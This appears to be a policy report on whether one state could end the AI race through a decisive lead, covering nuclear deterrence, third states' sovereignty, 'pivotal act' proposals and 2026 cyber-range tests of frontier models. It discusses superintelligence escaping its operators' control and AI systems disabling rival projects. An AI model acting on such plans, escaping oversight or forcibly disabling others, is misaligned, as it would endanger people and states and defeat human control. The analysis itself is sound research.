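# Ending the AI Race with a Decisive Lead: Strategic Stability and the Sovereignty of Other States

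## The race, the decisive lead and the states outside it

The AI race is a competition, mainly between companies and governments in the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Its furthest goal is superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Some strategists think that whoever first has superintelligence could use it to stop every rival project, which would end the race and leave one state dominant over all the others.

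### Superintelligence and the decisive lead

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go further, and they suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The difference matters for strategy. AGI could spread through many economies at once, in which case, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state might gain more from using it widely than from having built it first. Being first could be decisive only if capability jumped very fast. The usual account of how that might happen is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems and a small lead compounds into a large one.

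In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what the winner of an AI race could gain. His definition, as quoted by Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, is a lead in technology and other respects big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter test, borrowed from a forthcoming work by Coates. The holder must be able to get its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state eighteen months ahead of everyone, and able to win any war during those months, might meet Bostrom's definition, but it would fail the stricter test unless it could also keep the others from catching up. In this report, "decisive lead" means the stricter kind.

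Ordinary superiority falls well short of a decisive lead. The United States was stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet Mateusz counts all three wars as failures, which is harsh in the case of Iraq, where the United States did at least remove the regime. A decisive lead over a nuclear-armed rival is even harder to achieve, because the leader would have to take away the rival's ability to retaliate.

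### Stability, deterrence and sovereignty

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new weapons. Crisis stability concerns the hours and days of a confrontation. It holds when each side knows that its forces would survive an attack, so neither has to fire early for fear of losing them. Arms-race stability concerns the years before a confrontation, and it holds when neither side expects to gain from a sudden build-up. Crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability, since both arsenals may be safe today while one side works on something that would make the other's useless in five years. A race to superintelligence risks creating roughly that situation.

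In June 1990, Washington and Moscow issued a joint statement that Katzke and Futerman call the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. The two governments wanted to remove the "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by giving priority to "highly survivable systems", weapons that an attacker could not reliably destroy. They were bargaining over missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count. AI is hard to count, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same systems and disagree about which side is stronger.

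A state has a second-strike capability when enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate with unacceptable damage. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are the usual means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how the United States tried in the 1940s and 1950s to lock in its numerical lead over the Soviet Union. American policy moved to secure retaliation only as that lead shrank, and then, from the early 1960s, to mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither should start one. Military planners never stopped considering a "counterforce" strike, which would cripple the enemy's weapons before they could be launched, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large AI lead could revive this option. Whether that is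 right matters to less advanced states. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nuclear deterrence is a key check on the ability of technologically powerful states to impose their preferences on less advanced adversaries.

A state can coerce another by deterring it, which means threatening it so that it does not act, or by compelling it, which means threatening it so that it acts or gives up something it has already begun. Compelling is generally harder, a point associated with the economist Thomas Schelling, because a deterred state can claim that it never meant to act, while a compelled one has to give way publicly. Demanding that a rival close its AI laboratories is an attempt to compel. Nuclear weapons give the rival a strong reason to think it can refuse, though they do not protect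 it from every kind of pressure. Winter-Levy readily granted to the interviewer, Rodriguez, that coercion remains possible under nuclear deterrence.

Sovereignty is a state's legal independence together with its practical ability to decide its own affairs. International law protects legal independence, most clearly by forbidding the use of force against another state's political independence. A country can remain legally independent and still lose much of its practical control, for instance if its hospitals, tax office and army all run on a model that a foreign supplier can switch off. Governments that speak of "AI sovereignty" mostly mean practical control of their own chips, data centres and models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal doubts that this is realistic for middle powers, the states too weak to win the race but strong enough to influence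 it.

### Who is racing, and how far apart they are

Three American companies lead as of December 2026: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among them, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of companies making competitive systems and no equivalent leading trio. Those companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance and a late entrant, the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and the model reached the top three on the model marketplace OpenRouter within weeks of its release in June 2026. Gul concludes that China has no single point of failure. This is a problem for any proposal to stop every rival, because there are many of them and at least one can train a competitive model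 without Nvidia's hardware.

The US government talks about racing far more openly than China's does. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's national programmes, from the 2017 AI development plan to the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, as aiming to put AI into manufacturing, health care, science and government services. But China's military and security agencies have long wanted the technology too. The clearest American advantage is in computing power. Segal puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance, the combined power of the chips that train and run AI models, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, compared with 15 per cent for China.

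Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models run from almost nothing to most of a year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the American flagship models at the time in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, and Axios then published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also described the gap as almost completely closed, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent. By late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under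 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) had raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months.

Part of this disagreement comes from measuring the lead in different units, score or time. When the best models crowd together near the top of a benchmark, a 3 per cent difference in score can still take half a year to make up. The rest arises because the gap varies by task. Cyber skills probably deserve the most weight here, since any plan to disable rival projects would rely on them. In July 2026, the same month as the headline about an erased lead, a joint test by the British and American institutes found a wide gap in these skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required attacking the software engine inside the Chrome browser, the leading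 models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

These figures cover only released models, so they leave out those that laboratories keep in-house. They also don't show where Chinese capability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) from a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how large the second part is, but if it is large, a seven-month lead could grow once the leader restricted access to its models.

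### Why a rival may not distinguish a company from its government

Companies race for customers and revenue and may go out of business if they lose, while states race for security and may fear for their survival if they fall behind. In the United States, much more money goes into the commercial race. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that Segal quotes, says it is plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

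A rival government may see the race between companies and the race between states as one race. Patell and Guest point out that the US government can buy what the companies make, and that it has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military awards with a ceiling of $200 million. It may also draw closer to the companies as the technology grows more important. Even if it does neither, an adversary may believe it has. They cite Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at the board game Go, and who consistently treated the company's ability as an extension of American state power.

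The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how ambiguous the evidence can look from outside. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while, as Segal notes, Anthropic's model was supporting US military operations in Iran. An American might see a company defying its government, but a military planner in Beijing would more likely notice that the US military was using the company's model despite the dispute.

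Americans have similar grounds to suspect China. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" speeds technologies such as AI to its armed forces. In July 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, relayed reports that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on their models. The think tank added that open models would be hard to control because they are already public (FDD, 2026).

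### Whether there is a race at all

Everyone agrees that the companies are competing, but not that two states are racing each other to superintelligence. Mateusz traces the present form of the claim that states are racing to 2024, when the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Machines of Loving Grace*.

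Those who see a race can cite the 2025 US intelligence threat assessment, quoted in Just Security, which concluded that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the Chinese Communist Party regards AI as central to its competition with the United States, and that Chinese developers smuggle chips and rent foreign hardware to get around their shortage of computing power.

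Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, Beijing does not talk or behave as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Washington has not consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Even the USCC, the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, now describes "divergent national strategies" in *Two Loops* (2026), with American laboratories betting on ever more computing power and China on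 open models and rapid deployment.

Much of this evidence can be reconciled. A government could push hard to become the most influential AI power by 2030, an ambition about industry, standards and military strength, without believing in superintelligence. The intelligence assessment is therefore good evidence of rivalry but weak evidence of a race for a decisive lead. The sceptics' case also has a weakness, because it rests partly on the absence of technology controls, and the Commerce Ministry's reported meetings suggest that Beijing is at least thinking about some. On balance, the sceptics seem right about China's declared aims, but this is fragile reassurance, because they also warn that China may feel forced to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is doing so.

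### The states outside it

A third state is one that is affected by who wins the lead but is not competing for it. Third states differ in what they could lose and what they can bargain with, and most fall into four groups.

Nuclear-armed states such as Russia, France, India and Pakistan can deter an invasion today. An AI lead that made their arsenals useless would remove that protection, so they have a stake in the race even if they never train a large model. Chokepoint holders control a step in the AI supply chain that others cannot replace quickly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only company that builds the most advanced machines for printing them. This gives them influence but also makes them worth threatening. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

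Hosts of data centres, especially the Gulf states, offer energy, land and capital in exchange for computing power on their own soil. The chips may belong to a foreign company and be subject to a foreign government's export rules, and the buildings are potential targets in a conflict. Most of the remaining countries are dependent users, which rent models from abroad and have little to withhold except their business.

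The groups overlap. India has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on foreign chips, while South Korea makes memory chips and hopes to build its own models. Segal's middle powers, which include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, all hope to find an advantage in some part of the supply chain and to gain as much from using AI widely as others do from inventing it. Segal warns that these countries may never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly. Weaker countries could be harmed sooner, since a company in a dispute with one of them over taxes or content moderation could cut off access to the company's models without a government order.

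## How one dominant system is supposed to end the race

People have proposed ending the AI race by winning it, for two different reasons. Some fear that a careless developer will eventually build an AI that nobody can control, and they want the first careful developer to stop the rest. Others mainly fear that an authoritarian state will reach superintelligence first. Both groups propose much the same plan, in which one project gets so far ahead that it can shut the others down and prevent them from restarting.

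### Why there might be only one winner

In his 2014 book, Bostrom asked whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a lone AI, a democracy, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

Whether one project pulls far ahead depends on how long its lead is compared with the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom worked through a case in which the takeoff lasts a year and a six-month lead is enough. Progress is slow for the first nine months, because people still do most of the work of improving the system. After that, the system does most of the work itself and completes the takeoff in three months. The front-runner therefore has strong superintelligence at month 12,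 while the follower, which started at month six, doesn't reach the fast phase until month 15.

Six months is close to the average gap between released American and Chinese models, so that part of the example is plausible. But the three leading American companies are probably much closer to each other than that, and the example also assumes that the climb starts slowly and then speeds up.

Bostrom also asked whether the winner would use its advantage. It might hold back because governments dislike risking what they already have, conspirators fear that their partners will turn on them, and conquest takes lives and money. A large enough technological lead removes those losses. A state that could disarm every other state at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be far more tempted to strike first than the United States was in 1945.

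### The safety case

Making one AI safe doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous one built elsewhere. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) therefore divided safety proposals into local and global solutions. A local solution makes one system safe, for instance by confining it. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They found only four kinds of global solution: ban advanced AI, let the first superintelligence prevent any others, let many AIs police one another, or merge people with AI. They thought a ban would need a powerful world government to enforce it.

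Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that only drastic action by the leader could stop others from building a lethal AI system. The chips that train AI are everywhere and published algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build one. He guessed that five other actors would have the capability within two years of the leader. If all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't help either, because somebody else would build a stronger one six months later.

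The first group with a controllable AGI must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an uncontrollable AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he doesn't recommend but offers as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also denies that a weak pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop everyone else. If a weak AI were enough, people could do the job today without it.

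This is a serious argument against relying on treaties. A treaty binds the governments that sign it but does little about a government that cheats or a group that buys enough cheap chips ten years later, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might find both.

Turchin and colleagues add that the first project may be the most careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project checked whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, whereas the Soviet Union later exploded a bomb over its own troops. This is weak evidence, since the United States also marched soldiers towards its nuclear tests in Nevada.

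The safety case depends most of all on how bad the alternative is. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk is reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is otherwise nearly certain, but terrible for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent. He doesn't expect to get even those odds, because he thinks nobody is on course to control an AI that powerful.

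His institute, MIRI, has moved away from the idea. In the 2000s it planned to build the first friendly AI itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, now argue on MIRI's behalf for an internationally agreed halt. They rate a US national project to take control of AI development as high-risk for loss of control, war and locking in a bad regime, but rate it well for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

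### The version for governments

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the plan, the state carries it out instead of the laboratory. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. As evidence of what a lead in superintelligence would mean, he cites the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't show that such a lead would work against a country that has them.

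Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained nothing. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side that cheated could gain everything. He would rather have the democracies hold a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, such as by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A lead of two months, he says, would leave no margin for safety. The United States is at most months ahead of China, so by his own standard it is well short of the lead his plan needs.

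*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this way of thinking the "dominance doctrine". The paper reconstructs the doctrine from its proponents' writings as three steps. First, an intelligence explosion widens a small lead. The leader then turns its AI into weapons and defences that nobody can match. Finally, it stops all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, with little loss to itself.

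Proponents of dominance and those who expect AI to cause human extinction disagree mainly about whether the operators can keep control. Proponents must also reject the more ordinary view that AI will transform economies without overturning the military balance. Their plan works only if an AI can defeat nuclear powers and still follow its operators' instructions.

Some advocates of a decisive lead don't want to attack anyone. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who hopes democracies might turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991". They also observe that people with this milder view don't confidently predict that the democracies will win. Such people favor racing because they think losing would be worse.

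### Four ways to stop the others

Advocates are often vague about how the winner would stop everyone else, but they hint at four plans, which would require very different things of other countries.

Covert disabling would damage rival projects without warning. This is dangerous partly because a government that has received no demand can't avoid the attack by complying. If it discovers the cause of the damage, it may conclude that a war has begun, and Turchin and colleagues note that international law might support that conclusion. Third states would also be targets, since many of the relevant chips are in their data centres, and the leader would have to keep monitoring them to prevent rebuilding. If a company tried this alone, its own government would have strong reason to seize the system.

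An ultimatum at least gives the rival a choice, but to comply it must close its most advanced projects, let the leader verify this, and back down publicly. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece, proposes a deal under which nobody builds superintelligence, backed by an American threat to stop "China or anyone else". The threat would rely on power that the United States already has, so this variant doesn't need a superintelligence to enforce it. "Anyone else" includes third states, which would have to obey terms that two larger powers had settled.

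A defensive shield would leave rival projects running and try to make their products harmless, for instance by securing computer networks, producing vaccines quickly and intercepting missiles. This plan interferes least with rivals' laboratories, but a shield that stopped missiles would also stop retaliation, and a nuclear-armed rival would see little difference between facing such a shield and losing its weapons. Third states would have to decide whether to shelter under the shield and what to give in return, probably bases, sensors and access to their networks. A shield also does the least to end the race, because an uncontrollable AI could still emerge inside a rival's borders.

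Aschenbrenner himself prefers to offer rivals a share of the benefits. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and share the peaceful uses of superintelligence, and they would agree to stop racing. Rivals would have to accept permanent second place and trust the promise. Third states would get access to the technology in exchange for giving up the right to develop the most dangerous kinds. Such offers are hard to make believable. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences he hoped to build, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share their milking machines. Aschenbrenner's offer is also effectively an ultimatum, because he expects rivals to accept it when they have no other option.

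### Whether the plan itself makes others more dangerous

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he objects to the conclusion that the first laboratory should shut down the others by force.

Critch's main objection to a laboratory destroying its competitors' hardware is about the years beforehand. The laboratory needs staff who are willing to do it, and some of them will leave and talk about the plan. Competitors then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they hurry and take more risks. Inside the laboratory, people who think of themselves as alone against the world start to distrust each other, and once they have a powerful tool they feel pressure to use it before someone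 stops them. Critch would rather have developers show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders and win support for regulation. He accepts that the world may need some way to destroy hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI companies to plan it.

One commenter replied that this was no use to people who had no way to persuade the United Nations to care: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), suggested that many states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system" that detected rogue AI and shut it down. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this would require monitoring every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

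Yudkowsky is right that any reliable way of stopping all dangerous AI involves coercing somebody, but this doesn't resolve the complaint about intentions. States that build a monitoring system together and in stages can object as it grows, and none of them can easily use it against the others. They would have neither protection against a single owner who plans to disable everyone else.

Critch was writing about companies, and his objection is stronger when the planner is a state. A company that fears sabotage can hire guards or go to court, but Turchin and colleagues warn that a nuclear-armed government might launch a preemptive nuclear strike on a project designed to attack it once complete. They compare such a project to the strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, a device so threatening that building it could be a greater provocation than a nuclear attack. They conclude that people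 should look for better solutions.

### Five conditions

All four versions have the same goal, and a plan that relies on a dominant AI can achieve it only if five things are true.

1. The lead is decisive, even against nuclear-armed rivals.
2. Rivals do not strike first, either at the AI project or at the country behind it.
3. The system obeys the people who are supposed to control it.
4. Its owner is restrained, and uses it to stop dangerous AI without going on to rule everyone else.
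5. The ban lasts through changes of government, cheaper chips and better algorithms.

If the five conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. For the plan to have an 80 per cent chance, each condition would need to be almost 96 per cent likely. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

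The conditions are certainly not independent. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be as high as 80 per cent, if they always held or failed together, or as low as zero, if each failed in a different fifth of the possible futures, so that exactly one always failed. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the project is as likely to be well run as badly run, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding if it is well run and a 65 per cent chance if it isn't. Each condition still averages 80 per cent, but all five now hold about 44 per cent of the time.

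Some links make others more likely to hold. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead makes obedience more likely because it leaves time for safety work. Other links conflict. An AI that can disarm a nuclear power is harder to control than one that can't, and an owner restrained enough to trust may be reluctant to enforce a ban by force for decades. The clearer it becomes that the lead will be decisive, the more a rival has to gain by attacking first.

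For this reason, each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions hold. Someone may think it 80 per cent likely that rivals won't strike, but only because in many futures the American lead comes to nothing and rivals have no reason to strike. The plan depends on the chance that they hold back when they can see defeat coming. If that chance is 50 per cent and the other figures stay at 80, the overall probability falls to about 20 per cent.

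This arithmetic can mislead, because any plan looks unlikely to succeed when divided into enough steps, and a treaty would have its own list of steps. It also ignores how much the failures differ in severity. A one-in-three chance of success might be acceptable if most failures were harmless, as when the lead proves too small and the race goes on. But an early strike could mean nuclear war, and a disobedient superintelligence could mean extinction.

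### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The nearest precedent is the period between the first American atomic test in July 1945 and the first Soviet one in August 1949. For 49 months the United States alone had the most powerful weapon in the world, and some Americans and their allies wanted to use that time to make sure nobody else ever got it.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to declassified figures, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. The bombs of 1948 were stored unassembled, a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial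 capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe.

Washington first tried an offer, which Bernard Baruch presented at the United Nations in June 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, since the United States and its friends could easily outvote it. The plan had failed by the end of the year. It would have required Moscow to stop its own programme and open its territory while the Americans still had the weapon, and an offer to share the benefits of superintelligence would require roughly the same of Beijing.

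Others favoured threatening or using force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and later campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in 1946 for pressing the Soviet Union to join an international confederation and treating a lasting refusal as grounds for war. He expected Moscow to give way, but admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

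Truman's government never issued the ultimatum, and it overestimated how much time it had. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium and that the United States and Britain could buy up most of the world's supply. Soviet engineers got ore from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere. In 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. It repeated those dates in September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

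The American atomic monopoly spurred the Soviet project on. Stalin set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied the design that the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin by land from June 1948 to May 1949, and the Western powers responded with an airlift. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a signal, but a threat to use a few dozen atomic bombs over a blockade was hardly believable, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. The bomb may still have discouraged Stalin from attacking the airlift.

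This history also undercuts Aschenbrenner's argument that American leadership produced the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and that this is the only path shown to work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after the American nuclear monopoly ended. By then five countries had the bomb, and the treaty let all of them keep it. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, so two rivals were jointly limiting everyone else, which is a poor precedent for a single winner stopping its rival.

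A defender of the plan can fairly answer that the United States never really tried to use its atomic lead this way. It built bombs slowly until 1948 and had largely demobilised its army. The American lead also couldn't compound as an AI lead might, because atomic bombs didn't design better atomic bombs. And the bombs could stop a foreign programme only by killing enormous numbers of people, while a superintelligence might be able to do it without killing anyone, which would make the threat easier to believe.

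Other differences make the plan harder now. Even with the design Fuchs passed on, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A spy who copied a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. The builders of an AI system also have to consider whether it will obey them, which was not a concern with the bomb. And in 1946 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an ultimatum, while today China has several hundred and Russia several thousand.

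## Would the lead be large enough to disarm rivals?

A lead over a nuclear-armed rival is decisive only if the leading state can permanently stop every rival AI project and the rival cannot respond with nuclear weapons. If the United States shut down every data centre in China but left China's missile submarines at sea, Beijing could threaten American cities until the data centres were running again. Destroying the submarines would not be enough either if a few copies of a good model survived, because somebody would use them to restart the race.

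### What the leader would have to stop

An AI project needs data centres, chips, trained models and skilled people. Large data centres are the easiest of these to find because they are huge buildings with large power lines. Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, thinks governments could also track the most advanced chips if only a few companies make them. But in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he doubts that anyone could tell from outside whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. A leader that wanted to be sure would have to get inside the rival's data centres, or disable far more of them than necessary, including those that serve banks and hospitals.

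Brundage calls computing power whose use nobody has accounted for "dark compute." Agreements between states, which are his subject, could still work with a little of it, but a plan to stop every rival project could work only if there were almost none. China's ability to train a competitive model on its own chips makes such a plan harder still, because the leader would also have to stop China's chip factories.

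A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can keep a copy on a few drives in a safe, out of reach of any network attack. Brundage cites a 2025 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. The people who develop models are harder to deal with than the files, because an attack on computers leaves their knowledge intact, and killing or detaining them would rule out a bloodless victory.

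Cyberattacks on national programmes have also tended to delay them, but the plan requires much more than delay. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A leader in AI would have to attack many targets at once, and do so repeatedly. Suppose there are 20 rival projects and it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, independently of the rest. Its chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and it would run a similar risk of failure whenever they tried to rebuild.

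### How long a lead lasts

Theft could end a lead in model quality overnight. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, though, and the United States has far more of them than China. A plan that relied on running millions of copies as researchers or hackers might therefore survive a theft that would defeat a plan based on one secret method.

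Copying is slower than stealing but harder to prevent. Rivals can train on a stronger model's answers, or learn from the news that a capability is possible. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, give advanced capabilities to people who could never have trained such a model themselves, and developers can't recall the files. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Its later tests found a narrower gap, though it warned that open models might not match the best closed models' sharp jump in spring 2026.

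The first of those closed models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI matched it within weeks. That didn't help China directly, but it suggests that the jump came from general progress in programming and autonomy by several developers, and owed little to any one company's secret. Attackers have benefited too. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, hackers now combine ready-made attack software with cheap open models.

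The value of a lead depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The institute measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival could, and one with the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants could handle tasks about 34 times as long. At the institute's previous estimate of eight months per doubling, those figures fall to 1.8 and eight. Nobody knows what multiple would be enough to shut down a rival's whole programme, but 2.8 probably isn't.

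IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the lead might also grow if one side automated AI research first and set off an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expected copying to be too slow then, since even a rival that watched the leader closely would need time to switch methods. Jialin Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), replies that the leader needs time too. For example, scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb didn't explode until July 1945. Wu argues that rivals meanwhile only have to find a way to resist, which usually takes less time than finding a way to dominate, and that some may be working where the leader doesn't know to look.

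This is a fair point about physical weapons, but it's less reassuring about cyberattacks, which a leader could launch soon after developing them.

### What the cyber tests of 2026 measured

The evidence that AI could carry out such an attack became much stronger during 2026. The AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan an attack, chain many steps together and recover from its own mistakes. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

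The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the cyber range The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Because it got stuck in the office-computer part of that network, the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

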